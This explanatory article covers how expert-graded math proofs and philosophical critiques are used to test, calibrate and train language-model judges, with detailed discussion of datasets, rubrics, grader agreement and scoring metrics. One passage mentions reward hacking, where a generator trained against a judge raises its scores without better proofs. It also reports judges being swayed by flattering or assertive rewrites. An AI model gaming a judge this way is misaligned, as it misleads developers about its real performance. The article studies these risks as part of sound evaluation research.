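# Using graded model solutions to test and train language-model judges

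## What a judge is and what graded solutions are for

A language-model judge is a language model that reads a task and another model's solution to it, then grades the solution. Developers use judges where no simple program can check the work, as with long proofs, essays and philosophical arguments. Judges make mistakes, so researchers collect solutions that experts have graded and compare the judge's grades with the experts'. People also use these collections to choose a judge's instructions, train it, and correct its results.

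The first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad fixes two positive integers *k* and *d* and asks for a proof that, for every large enough odd *n*, all the digits of *n* to the power *k*, written in base 2*n*, are greater than *d*. If a language model writes a proof, an answer key doesn't help to grade it, because the problem already states what has to be proved. So a second model receives the problem and the proof and has to return a mark from 0 to 7, the usual olympiad scale. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) uses this problem as an opening example, and adds that a key would be of limited use even for problems that have a final answer, since the answer can be right while the reasoning is flawed.

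The first model is the *generator* and the second is the *judge*, which much of the literature calls a verifier, an evaluator or a grader. Suppose an olympiad expert has also given the proof a 3. The problem, the proof and the 3 together make one *graded solution*, and the 3 is its *reference grade*. If the judge gives the proof a 5, its grade is two points too high. Ma and colleagues collected 435 graded solutions in a dataset called ProofBench.

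The judge and the expert both need to know what a score of 3 means. A *rubric* gives general rules that hold for every task. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) use a short rubric that gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap. A *marking scheme* applies to a single problem. The second problem of the same olympiad asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. The scheme that Ma and colleagues print for it awards one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two points for each of three later steps. It caps the total at 5 if the final lemma is flawed and gives no points for working through specific examples. The judge may also receive a *reference solution*, which is a known correct solution, or it may receive none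 of these. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) test judges both with a reference solution and marking scheme and "blind", with only the problem and the candidate proof.

This also applies outside mathematics. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes LMCA, a dataset in which the task is to criticise a short text on a subject such as ethics or decision theory, and the solution is the critique. Experts give each critique seven ratings from 0 to 1, including one for how central the attacked point is, one for how well the attack succeeds, and an overall rating.

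Experts could do all the grading themselves, but they don't, mainly because it takes too long. Cooper and colleagues put the average time for a short item at 5 to 15 minutes, and *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, the group's announcement of an early version, mentions ratings that took more than 30. Some systems need far more grading than experts could do at that pace. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues start with 64 candidate proofs and generate 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses per problem before any revision. Benchmarks need less grading, but *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) still calls the scoring of full proofs a bottleneck. Language-model judges have therefore taken over scoring benchmarks and supplying the rewards that train generators.

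The practice got its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

### Scoring one solution or comparing two

Marking a proof out of 7 is *pointwise* grading, in which the judge scores one solution by itself. In *pairwise* grading, the judge receives two solutions to the same task and picks the better one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes a typical prompt of each kind. With the pointwise prompt, which lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, the judge gives a single integer from 0 to 100. With the pairwise prompt, the judge sees two responses to one question and answers A, B or a tie.

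Pairwise grading soon takes many more judgements than pointwise grading, because *n* solutions make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 16 candidate proofs need 16 pointwise grades but 120 comparisons. A pairwise verdict also only ranks the two solutions, and the better of two proofs may still be worthless. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) treats pairwise grading as central to preference collection, and pointwise grading as the method for cases where the absolute grade matters, such as scoring students' work. In *Finetuning LLM Judges for Evaluation*, Wolfe bases the choice on the criterion instead. He argues that asking which of two responses is more factual makes little sense, because a response is either factual or it isn't, whereas matters of taste are easier to settle by comparison.

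Whether pointwise scoring or pairwise comparison is more reliable depends on what "reliable" means. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had nine judges score the answers of 42 systems pointwise and asked how far a single judge could be trusted to tell the systems apart. On the questions of MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, the reliability coefficient (1 is perfect) could not rise above 0.60 no matter how many questions one added, because the judges disagreed about the systems themselves. With only the six current-generation judges, the limit was 0.80. It rose to 0.986 when judges compared answers in pairs, in a test on 11 systems. But in pairwise comparison, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first (a position effect).

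But in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found a serious weakness in pairwise grading. When they rewrote the lower-ranked response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, the judge's preference reversed in about 35% of cases under pairwise grading and 9% under pointwise grading. Where two responses followed their instructions equally well, pairwise judges declared a tie at most 7.3% of the time, while pointwise judges gave identical scores in at least 84.6% of cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports something similar for two small OpenAI models. Their pointwise scores for two sets of responses did not differ significantly, but they still picked winners in pairwise grading, and those choices were unstable.

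I don't think these findings conflict.

Anand measured whether judges agree with one another about whole systems over many questions, and judges that all overrate confident prose would agree very well. Tripathi and colleagues measured whether an individual verdict stays the same after a change that should not affect it. Some of the robustness of pointwise scoring may also come from coarse scores, since a judge that gives most responses the same score is hard to push into reversing its verdict. Tripathi and colleagues used four open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families as judges, so the exact rates may not carry over to current models.

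A set of solutions with pointwise reference grades can also test a judge on pairwise comparisons. For example, if two proofs of the same problem have grades of 2 and 6, the judge should prefer the one with the 6. A set that records only the winner of each comparison can't be used for pointwise tests, because it doesn't contain the grades.

### A number alone, or an analysis first

A judge can output a grade and nothing else. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a team working with the LMCA ratings asks the model for a single digit from 0 to 9. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The team averages the ten digits, weighting each by its probability. A model that puts half its probability on 6 and half on 8 gives a 7. The calculation takes one pass through the model and involves no random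 sampling.

The alternative is a judge that writes an analysis and then a grade that depends on it. The analysis differs from run to run, so users often average the grades from several runs. The survey *Trust but Verify!* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) calls this kind of judge generative and the first kind discriminative.

An example in *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the case for having a judge write out its reasoning before it gives a score. A man cancels a $60 cable package and buys three streaming services. One costs $10, and the other two cost $10 *each*, less 20% for taking them together. The generator's solution overlooks the word "each", prices the pair at $8 instead of $16, and gives a saving of $42 instead of $34. A judge that only gave a score put the probability that this solution was correct at 0.999. A judge that checked the solution step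 by step found the pricing error and put the probability at 0.0015.

Broader tests also found that judges do better when they reason before giving a verdict, though the gains varied widely. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta et al., 2025) tested small Qwen 3 models on pairwise tasks. Reasoning first raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 10.5 points and took 1.82 times the computation, while putting seven worked examples in the prompt raised it by 4.5 points and took 8.16 times. The benefit was smaller on LMCA. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* measures how often a judge puts two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs that the experts rated far apart. Writing an analysis first reduced this error from 0.1082 to 0.0997 for Qwen 3.6-27B and from 0.0651 to 0.0501 for Claude Opus 4.8. The stronger model gained more here,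 but *Multi-Crit* (2025), which studied judges of images and text, found that smaller models gained more. It also found larger gains on verifiable reasoning than on open-ended tasks, which may partly explain the modest effect on philosophical critiques.

An analysis can also lead to the wrong grade. One LMCA text presents an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The objection in one critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, since the premise is only about what somebody believes. Claude Opus 4 went through all seven dimensions in writing, accepted the objection and gave the critique 0.9. A human reader can at least use the written analysis to see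 where the judgment went wrong.

### Five uses of one graded set

The most direct use of graded solutions is to test a judge. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes the correlation between models' overall ratings and the experts' average ratings on LMCA, a dataset that has grown to 1,461 critiques with 2,140 expert ratings. Because the experts disagree among themselves, the dataset's creators put the highest realistic correlation at about 0.85.

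Researchers can also use a graded set to choose how to set up the judge. Ma and colleagues tried combinations of model, reference material and instructions and kept the one whose grades were closest to the experts'. This selection leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas training adjusts them to bring the model's grades closer to the reference grades.

Calibration corrects a judge that ranks solutions well but marks them too high or too low. When Ma and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 only the problem and the proof, its marks were 0.92 points too high on average. With enough graded solutions, we can find which expert grade usually goes with each raw score and convert the scores accordingly. If the judge states its confidence, we can use the same solutions to check whether grades given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

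The last use corrects a reported average without changing the individual grades. Suppose a judge gives a new generator an average of 4.1 over 1,000 proofs. Experts then mark 100 of those proofs, chosen at random, and find that the judge's grades are 0.9 points too high on average. The better estimate of the generator's average is 3.2, with a margin of error that depends largely on those 100 expert marks.

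### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on pairs of inputs and desired outputs. For a judge, the input *x* is the task, the solution and the grading instructions, and the output *y* is the reference grade, perhaps with an analysis before it. Training lowers the loss

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, given the input and the output so far. If the right grade is 3 and the judge gives that token a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. The method needs the desired text in full. That is awkward for a judge that should write an analysis first, because experts usually leave a grade and few comments. The team behind *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* trained a number-only judge partly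 for this reason.

Reinforcement learning needs no model answer. The model produces its own outputs, each output gets a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Shao and colleagues train their judge this way. It writes an analysis of a proof and ends with a score *s′*, and if the output has the required format, the reward is 1 − |*s′* − *s*|, where *s* is the expert's score. A judge that gives 1 to a proof the expert scored 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5. In a second round of reinforcement learning, the generator writes proofs and the trained judge's score is the reward. This round is open to reward hacking, where the generator's scores rise but its proofs don't improve. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers combine supervised fine-tuning, tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks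 with verifiable results. A judge extends the last of these methods to tasks that have no checkable answer.

### Training, validation and test items

A judge trained on a graded solution may reproduce the grade it saw in training, so its agreement with the experts on that solution is weak evidence of how it will grade a new one. Researchers therefore divide a graded set into *training* items, used to update the model; *validation* items, used to make choices such as how long to train; and *test* items, kept for the final measurement.

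The LMCA training project is an example of this arrangement. The team repeated its experiment on five different divisions into training and test items, so that the result would not depend on one lucky division. In a follow-up on one of the divisions, it set aside a quarter of the training texts, with their critiques, for validation. This left 262 critiques for training instead of 343, but the team trained for twelve passes through the data instead of three. Error on the test items was 0.1106 before training, 0.0758 after the three-pass run and 0.0532 after the twelve-pass run. Setting aside whole texts matters because two critiques of the same text overlap a good deal, as do two proofs of the same problem. If one is in training and the other in the test, the judge has already been trained on some of what the test covers.

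Choosing a prompt calls for the same care, although it involves no training. If enough prompts are tried on the same items, one of them will do well by luck. The risk is greatest with small sets. The expert-made set of Ospanov and colleagues has 48 solutions, so changing a single grade can move the rate of exact agreement by two percentage points. Ma and colleagues both chose their final judge and measured its average error on ProofBench, so the error they report, 0.926 points, is probably a little too low. The choice itself looks safe, since o3's error ranged from 0.964 to 1.680 depending on the reference material alone. They also had experts grade 464 new proofs for their test of selecting the best of several proofs.

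Test items can also leak into training by accident, because developers gather training text from the web. Redwood Research, the organisation behind the LMCA dataset, shares the ratings only on request, which makes such a leak less likely.

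## How solutions are collected and graded

Olympiad problems are convenient for building a graded set because they come with official solutions that graders can consult, and mathematicians already share conventions for marking them. The 145 problems in ProofBench come from six contests held between 2022 and 2025, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, an undergraduate contest in the United States and Canada.

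The problems also have to be neither too easy nor too hard for the generators. If the generators solved every problem, or none, a judge that gave every proof the same grade could look accurate. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, therefore aimed for problems that models solve about half the time. Models solved about 65% of the problems from national contests, so the team added more problems from international contests. The finished set has 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems, and 43% of the proofs are correct.

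*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) uses 272 problems from university textbooks and qualifying exams. Published solutions to such problems may have been in a generator's training data, so the team reworded every problem by hand and had a model search the web for solutions. The search gave a clear result for 214 problems and found complete solutions to 88 of them. Average human grades for the problems with and without online solutions differed by only 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, so leaked solutions probably did not help the generators much.

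Each task in LMCA is a text to refute, called a position. Cooper and colleagues adapted 168 of the first 442 positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and forums. Others came from volunteers' philosophy coursework, and 68 were written mostly by language models.

### Which solutions go in

For each problem in ProofBench, Ma and colleagues took one proof from each of three deliberately strong generators (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1). When experts graded proofs by two much smaller models, about 70% earned no points. The team's final judge was off by an average of 0.43 points on the smaller models' proofs, compared with 0.93 on ProofBench, because it is easy to give a hopeless proof a zero. A set full of weak solutions therefore makes a judge look more accurate than it will be on nearly correct proofs.

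The five generators in QEDBench sometimes returned nothing because of a timeout or connection error. Gonzalez and colleagues retried up to three times and gave the generator a 0 for the problem if it still returned nothing. That is reasonable for ranking generators, but an item without a proof is no use for testing a judge.

Cooper and colleagues used judges' ratings to help choose some of the critiques in LMCA. Models wrote 478 of the first 951 critiques. For some of these, the team generated many candidates and had its best judges rate them all. It then picked the critiques on which the judges disagreed most, plus some that they rated highly, rightly or wrongly. The team made the final choice by hand, for variety and interest.

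Selecting critiques this way is a good use of expert time. An expert who spends ten minutes confirming that a critique is worthless usually learns little if all the judges already agree that it is, but when the judges disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. However, the selection underrepresents easy critiques, so a judge's error rate on LMCA is not an estimate of its error rate on critiques in general. It also puts the judges used for the selection at a disadvantage against later ones, since some critiques are in the set precisely because those judges overrated them. A good critique that every judge underrates will be included only if someone writes it or notices it.

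Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, found hard items without using a judge. They took questions with known answers, in subjects from law to programming, sampled several responses to each from GPT-4o, and checked the answers with a program. They dropped every question that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, and for each of the others they paired a right response with a wrong one. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Both responses come from the same model, so they are similar in style. But the set may be unusually hard for GPT-4o itself.

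The labels of these 350 pairs come from the known answers, so no expert has to grade the responses. Tan and colleagues argue that this method is also more reliable than asking crowdworkers, who may prefer the longer or more plausible response when a problem is hard. The program rejected some correct responses because of how the answer was formatted, so the team had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, check every response too and discarded those on which the two checks disagreed.

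When Dekoninck and colleagues required a valid proof as well as the right final answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Labels based only on final answers would have counted all those faulty proofs as correct.

### What each grade means

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote ProofBench's marking schemes from the problems and their official solutions. Before choosing Gemini, Ma and colleagues had two experts rate schemes from 0 to 3, where 3 meant as good as an expert grader's own. The experts preferred Gemini's schemes to o3's on 18 problems. On 36 further problems, they slightly preferred the schemes Gemini wrote without examples in its prompt. They considered about 85% of the schemes in the finished set sound. If that rate holds for all 145 problems, about 22 problems, with about 65 proofs between them, have a scheme with a noticeable fault.

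The most serious fault in the trial schemes was that they gave partial credit for stating a lemma without proving it or showing why it matters. They also tended to follow the official solution step by step. For one olympiad problem, the official scheme gave partial credit according to how strong a bound the student proved, but the model's scheme gave credit for steps of the official solution, so a student who proved a weaker bound by another route could get too little. Ma and colleagues told their graders to treat the scheme as a detailed reference rather than a checklist and to credit valid alternatives. This protects the grades from a bad scheme if the grader notices the problem.

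For QEDBench, GPT-5.2 Pro drafted a rubric for each problem and Gemini 3.0 Pro checked it. Experts then revised the rubrics until they matched the experts' own standards. Each proof gets a grade of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. The uneven spacing near the top separates oversights from errors. A proof that omits a small edge case gets 0.9. A proof with one false claim gets 0.75 if the mistake doesn't affect other parts of the proof, and 0.5 if it does.

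The Open Proof Corpus has only two grades, correct and incorrect. Dekoninck and colleagues told graders to accept a proof that would earn at least 5 points out of 7. A small calculation error is acceptable if it is easy to fix, but a proof that leaves out a long algebraic computation fails, even if it outlines the method. In QEDBench, Gonzalez and colleagues pass a proof only if it scores at least 0.9. The threshold for "correct" therefore differs between sets, and a judge that suits one set may look too strict or too lenient on another.

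LMCA's rubric needs more explanation, because a critique can be good or bad in several independent ways. Raters give seven numbers from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Question for the rater |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly would the position suffer if the attacked claims were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute the claims it attacks? |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true? |
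| Clarity | Can a careful reader pin down what the critique argues? |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique adds nothing to its argument? |
| Single issue | Does the critique keep to one objection? |
| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? |

Centrality and strength have fairly exact meanings. Suppose someone argues that Z is true if either X or Y is, and that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true. Z has a 75% chance of being true. If X is false, that falls to 50%, a loss of one third, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique halves our confidence in X, its strength is 0.5. The product, 1/6, measures how far the critique refutes the whole position. Raters start from this product for the overall rating, then adjust it for insight, clarity and errors. A perfect refutation in a rambling text full of mistakes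 may get only 0.5.

Raters often divide the credit differently between centrality and strength. One critique in the set is that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, still forces them to think strategically. One rater gave this critique 0.5 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are almost the same (0.335 and 0.320), and both raters gave 0.35 overall. Cooper and colleagues therefore don't try to settle disagreements that are only about centrality or strength.

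Under the rubric, if two readings of a position are equally plausible, the rater uses the one that is worse for the critique. A critique gets little or no credit for a point that anyone who held the position would obviously know already. Raters call such a point "priced in".

### Who grades, and what they see

Three experts from a team of five graded ProofBench. The team had experience at the level of the Putnam or a national olympiad. The other two mainly graded a separate set of proofs, used to test selecting the best of several. Two experts began with a trial on 108 proofs, discussed their differences and refined the procedure. For each proof, graders had the problem, the reference solutions, the marking scheme and, if they wanted it, a model's judgement.

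That last item is a risk because a grader who has read a model's judgement may drift towards it, and the reference grades would then favour judges that resemble the model. Dekoninck and colleagues were more careful. They showed graders a summary of possible gaps and errors, written by o4-mini, but instructed the model not to give a verdict. Graders said the summaries made them faster and more accurate. The team found no significant difference in how often graders agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after it introduced the summaries. This doesn't rule out a small effect, and the team left the summaries out of experiments in which o4-mini selected the proofs.

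Thirteen graders spent four weeks on the Open Proof Corpus, grading about 400 proofs each. All had competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it. They wrote a short justification for every verdict and could attach comments to particular sentences. They could also decline to grade a proof or mark their verdict as uncertain, and fewer than 3% of the proofs are marked uncertain. QEDBench took much longer per proof. Its team matched 48 experts to problems in their own fields, and the experts spent more than 1,000 hours on about 1,360 proofs, or roughly 45 minutes each.

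LMCA depends heavily on Emery Cooper, who rated 946 of the first 951 critiques. Five colleagues rated between 25 and 211 each. Raters don't see who or what wrote a critique, though they can often tell when it was a language model. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the set had grown to 560 positions, and Cooper had rated all but 16 of its 1,461 critiques. The number of ratings per critique has stayed at about 1.5, so most of the new effort went into adding critiques rather than getting more ratings of each.

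A grade alone doesn't show where a solution goes wrong. In QEDBench, Gonzalez and colleagues also had experts mark the errors in each solution, and the comments in the Open Proof Corpus sometimes identify one. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents datasets built mainly to provide marked errors. They cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban, and in most of them experts marked or described the errors in flawed solutions. Models made some of these errors on questions chosen for their difficulty. In other cases, a model inserted errors on request and experts reviewed them, and for one set of science questions experts wrote the flawed solutions themselves. The mixture is useful because a planted error may be easier or harder to spot than one a model makes unprompted.

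If the errors in a solution are marked, researchers can test whether a judge rejects it for the right reason. Recchia and colleagues score the verdict and the named error separately. Their programming data includes arguments that are right about a program having a bug but wrong about where it is. Experts considered 222 of the 319 medical items and 120 of the 192 Lojban items unambiguous and ready to use, so a team that wants 200 good items may have to collect 300.

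### Second grades and disagreements

Grading a solution twice helps show how reliable the first grade is. In ProofBench, 41% of the proofs have more than one grade, and the two graders were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Ma and colleagues regraded every proof from the 2025 contests and from two regional olympiads, rather than a random sample. This excluded the Putnam, which supplies a quarter of the problems, because ProofBench has no Putnam problems from 2025. The agreement rate may be different for Putnam proofs.

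When two grades were more than one point apart, the graders discussed the proof. They had to agree on whether it was incorrect (0), made partial progress (1–3), was nearly complete (4–6) or was fully correct (7), and then on a grade. Two grades could be only one point apart and still fall in different categories, as 6 and 7 do. The published grades are the ones the graders agreed on.

For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues had about 10% of the proofs graded twice, and the two verdicts matched for 90.4% of these. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and clarified the instructions where needed, but most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error. Gonzalez and colleagues assigned two experts to each problem where they could and brought in a third when the two disagreed.

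In LMCA, a rater who changes their mind after a discussion adds a new rating and notes the reason, and the original rating stays in the dataset. Every graded set should do the same. Most solutions get only one grade, and the best evidence of how noisy those grades are comes from comparing two raters' first grades for the same solution, which is impossible if the set keeps only the grades they later agreed on.

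Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she and the strongest judges disagreed most. This takes little effort and can catch slips, but it would miss any mistake that she and the judges both made.

### What discussion changes

Cooper and colleagues tested how much discussion changes ratings, using 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of the critiques, a fifth rated the first 43, and a sixth rated the first 23. At first, nobody saw anyone else's ratings. The raters then discussed their differences for 7 to 8 hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were to change a rating only if an argument about the critique convinced them, not just because others disagreed.

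The team treated the average of the final ratings as the best available truth. It measured each rater's distance from that average as a weighted mean of the differences on each dimension, where 0 means identical ratings. The raters' distances ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5, the best model at the time, had a distance of 0.169. These figures make the human raters look somewhat more accurate than they are, because each rater's final ratings are part of the average, and people who talk for eight hours may come to agree for reasons other than being right. Still, even before the discussion, every rater was closer to the final average than GPT-5 was.

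Much of the improvement did not require a meeting. Before the discussion, Cooper rechecked most of her own ratings, and her distance fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult the best judges' ratings while rechecking, but she felt they helped much less than looking again. For a team with a limited budget, a second look by the same expert may be better value than a meeting of six.

Large disagreements often arose because the raters had understood a position or a critique differently, or because they disagreed about how much detail a critique needs to refute anything. Some were about substance, such as whether a line of argument was basically right. Disagreements about correctness were usually easy to settle, because a rater had estimated the share of true claims by eye and got it wrong.

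Background knowledge made grading difficult elsewhere in the dataset. One position is that using IVF to choose a deaf child is morally like making a newborn deaf. A critique of it relies on a person-affecting view, roughly that an act can only be bad if it is bad for someone. Many people find this view intuitive, but it faces well-known objections, and the critique looks much weaker to a rater who takes them into account. The raters tried to give the objections neither too much weight nor too little, but didn't always agree on the right amount.

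After the discussion, nearly all of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters who held opposite views about a critique's conclusion still came to agree closely on the critique's strength. Three disagreements remained large. In one of them, the raters found each other's readings of the text implausible.

Raters also disagreed about an intuition. The position is that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removes their legs at birth. According to the critique, it is odd to call the first person free to walk. One rater gave the critique 0.35 overall, and the other three gave it between 0.70 and 0.78.

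The last was about whether a point had already been taken into account. The position is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The critique is that people have a right to choose where they live. Someone who proposes forced relocation has presumably thought of that, but may not have given it enough weight. The overall ratings were 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70.

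Experts can grade philosophical arguments fairly consistently, but they disagree for different reasons than graders of proofs do. A second person grading a proof mostly catches errors that the first one missed. In LMCA, many disagreements come from the texts themselves, and clearer positions would prevent some of them.

### The agreement ceiling

A judge that always gave the right grade would still disagree with the reference grades wherever the graders made a mistake. The *agreement ceiling* is the best score a judge can expect given these mistakes, and we can estimate it from how often graders disagree with one another.

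The calculation is easiest with two grades, as in the Open Proof Corpus. Suppose each grader gives the wrong verdict with probability *p*, independently of the other. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

$$(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904,$$

which gives *p* ≈ 0.05. A perfect judge would then match a single grader's verdict about 95% of the time, even though two graders match each other only 90.4% of the time. Dekoninck and colleagues compare judges with the 90.4%, and GPT-5 reached 90.8% when it took the majority verdict of five runs. It was therefore about as good as another human grader, but still about four points below the ceiling.

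The assumption of independence is doubtful. If both graders miss the same subtle error, they agree on the wrong verdict, and the formula counts that agreement as evidence of accuracy. The true error rate is then higher than 5%, and a perfect judge would score less than 95%.

In a simple model, each numerical rating is the true quality plus random noise. If the ratings of two equally noisy experts have a correlation of *r*, a judge that always reported the true quality would have a correlation of √*r* with either expert. According to Epoch AI, LMCA's estimated ceiling of about 0.85 comes from the roughly 50 critiques that four to six people rated. In the simple model, with one rating per critique, that ceiling would correspond to a correlation of about 0.72 between two experts.

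Better reference grades raise the ceiling. In the test with 52 critiques, Cooper and colleagues again treated the final average as the truth. A judge that reproduced it exactly would have an error of 0.126 against Cooper's first ratings, but only 0.079 against her rechecked ones. GPT-5's error against her first ratings was 0.206, and even a perfect judge would have had more than half that error.

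A judge can also score above the ceiling without being better at judging. The ceiling estimate assumes that graders' mistakes are random, so no judge could predict them. But a grader also has habits, such as being strict about vague wording, and a judge trained on that person's grades can learn them. This is a particular concern with LMCA, where one person rated almost everything.

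## Measuring agreement with human grades

Suppose an expert rates three critiques of the same text 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Judge A gives them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and judge B gives them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4. Judge A ranks the critiques correctly but rates them all near the middle. Judge B matches the expert's rating of the best critique but reverses the order of the other two. Which judge agrees better with the expert depends on the measure, and researchers use about ten.

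### Distance from the reference grade

Let $y_i$ be the reference grade of solution *i*, $\hat{y}_i$ the judge's grade, and *n* the number of solutions. The mean absolute error (MAE), root mean squared error (RMSE) and bias are

$$\text{MAE}=\frac1n\sum_i|\hat y_i-y_i|,\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i(\hat y_i-y_i)^2},\qquad \text{Bias}=\frac1n\sum_i(\hat y_i-y_i).$$

Judge A's errors are −0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, so its MAE is 0.233. Judge B's errors are 0, −0.3 and 0.3, so its MAE is 0.2. The RMSEs, which give large errors more weight, are closer together, at 0.252 for A and 0.245 for B. The bias is 0.033 for A and 0 for B. Two of B's three ratings are wrong by 0.3, but in opposite directions, so the errors cancel. A bias near zero is therefore no evidence that individual grades are accurate.

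For marks out of 7, Ma and colleagues also report the share within one point:

$$\frac1n\sum_i \mathbf 1\{|\hat y_i-y_i|\le 1\},$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. When o3 had a reference solution and a marking scheme, 76.5% of its marks on ProofBench were within one point of the experts'. This is easy to understand, but a 7 for a worthless proof counts no more heavily than a 7 for a proof that deserved 5.

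The share of marks within one point of the expert's also depends on rounding. Ma and colleagues ran o3 five times on each proof and combined the marks. The mean had a lower RMSE than the median (1.169 against 1.185) but a higher MAE (0.940 against 0.926). Those differences are small, but the share within one point was 69.7% for the mean and 77.7% for the median. Much of that gap is probably because the mean can be a fraction. If the expert's mark is 3 and the five runs give 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5, the median of 4 is within one point but the mean of 4.2 is not.

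### Order

Other measures ignore the distance between grades and look at pairs of solutions. Let *C* be the number of pairs that the judge and the expert put in the same order, and *D* the number that they put in opposite orders. Kendall's tau is

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for judge A. Judge B orders two pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so its tau is 1/3. Ma and colleagues use a variant called tau-b, which allows for ties. It divides *C* − *D* by $\sqrt{(N-T_y)(N-T_{\hat y})}$, where *N* is the total number of pairs, $T_y$ is the number with equal reference grades, and $T_{\hat y}$ is the number with equal grades from the judge. They compute tau-b separately for each problem, so a judge gets no credit for giving lower grades on harder problems. On ProofBench, o3's tau-b was 0.502. If there were no ties, that would mean o3 reversed about a quarter of the pairs.

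Tau counts every reversed pair equally, even if the expert's ratings were 0.45 and 0.43 and the difference is mostly noise. For LMCA, Cooper and colleagues therefore weight each mistake by the gap between the expert's ratings. The *weighted pairwise ranking error* for one text is

$$\frac1N\sum_{y_i>y_j}(y_i-y_j)\,w_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if the judge reverses the pair, 1/2 if it rates the two critiques equally, and 0 if it has the order right. The error for the whole dataset is the average over texts. Judge B's only mistake is on the pair that the expert rated 0.4 and 0.1, so its error is 0.3/3 = 0.1. Judge A's is 0.

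A text with only one critique has no pairs, so it is left out. The first published LMCA ranking, from September 2025, used 856 pairs from 255 texts.

The *Pearson correlation* uses the sizes of the ratings, but only relative to their averages:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(\hat y_i-\bar{\hat y})(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat y_i-\bar{\hat y})^2\,\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}},$$

where a bar marks an average. Adding a constant to all of a judge's ratings, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves *r* unchanged. Judge A therefore gets 0.99 even though its ratings run only from 0.4 to 0.6. Judge B gets 0.72. The *Spearman correlation* is the same calculation on ranks instead of ratings.

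| Measure | Judge A | Judge B | Better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.233 | 0.200 | B |
| Root mean squared error | 0.252 | 0.245 | B |
| Bias | 0.033 | 0 | B |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | 0.33 | A |
| Weighted pairwise ranking error | 0 | 0.1 | A |
| Pearson correlation | 0.99 | 0.72 | A |

Judge A's faults are easier to repair. If we multiply each rating's distance from the judge's average by four and shift the results slightly, the ratings become 0.87, 0.47 and 0.07, with an MAE of 0.044. We need other graded solutions to find the right multiplier. A conversion that preserves order can also reduce judge B's errors, but it can't correct the order of B's last two critiques.

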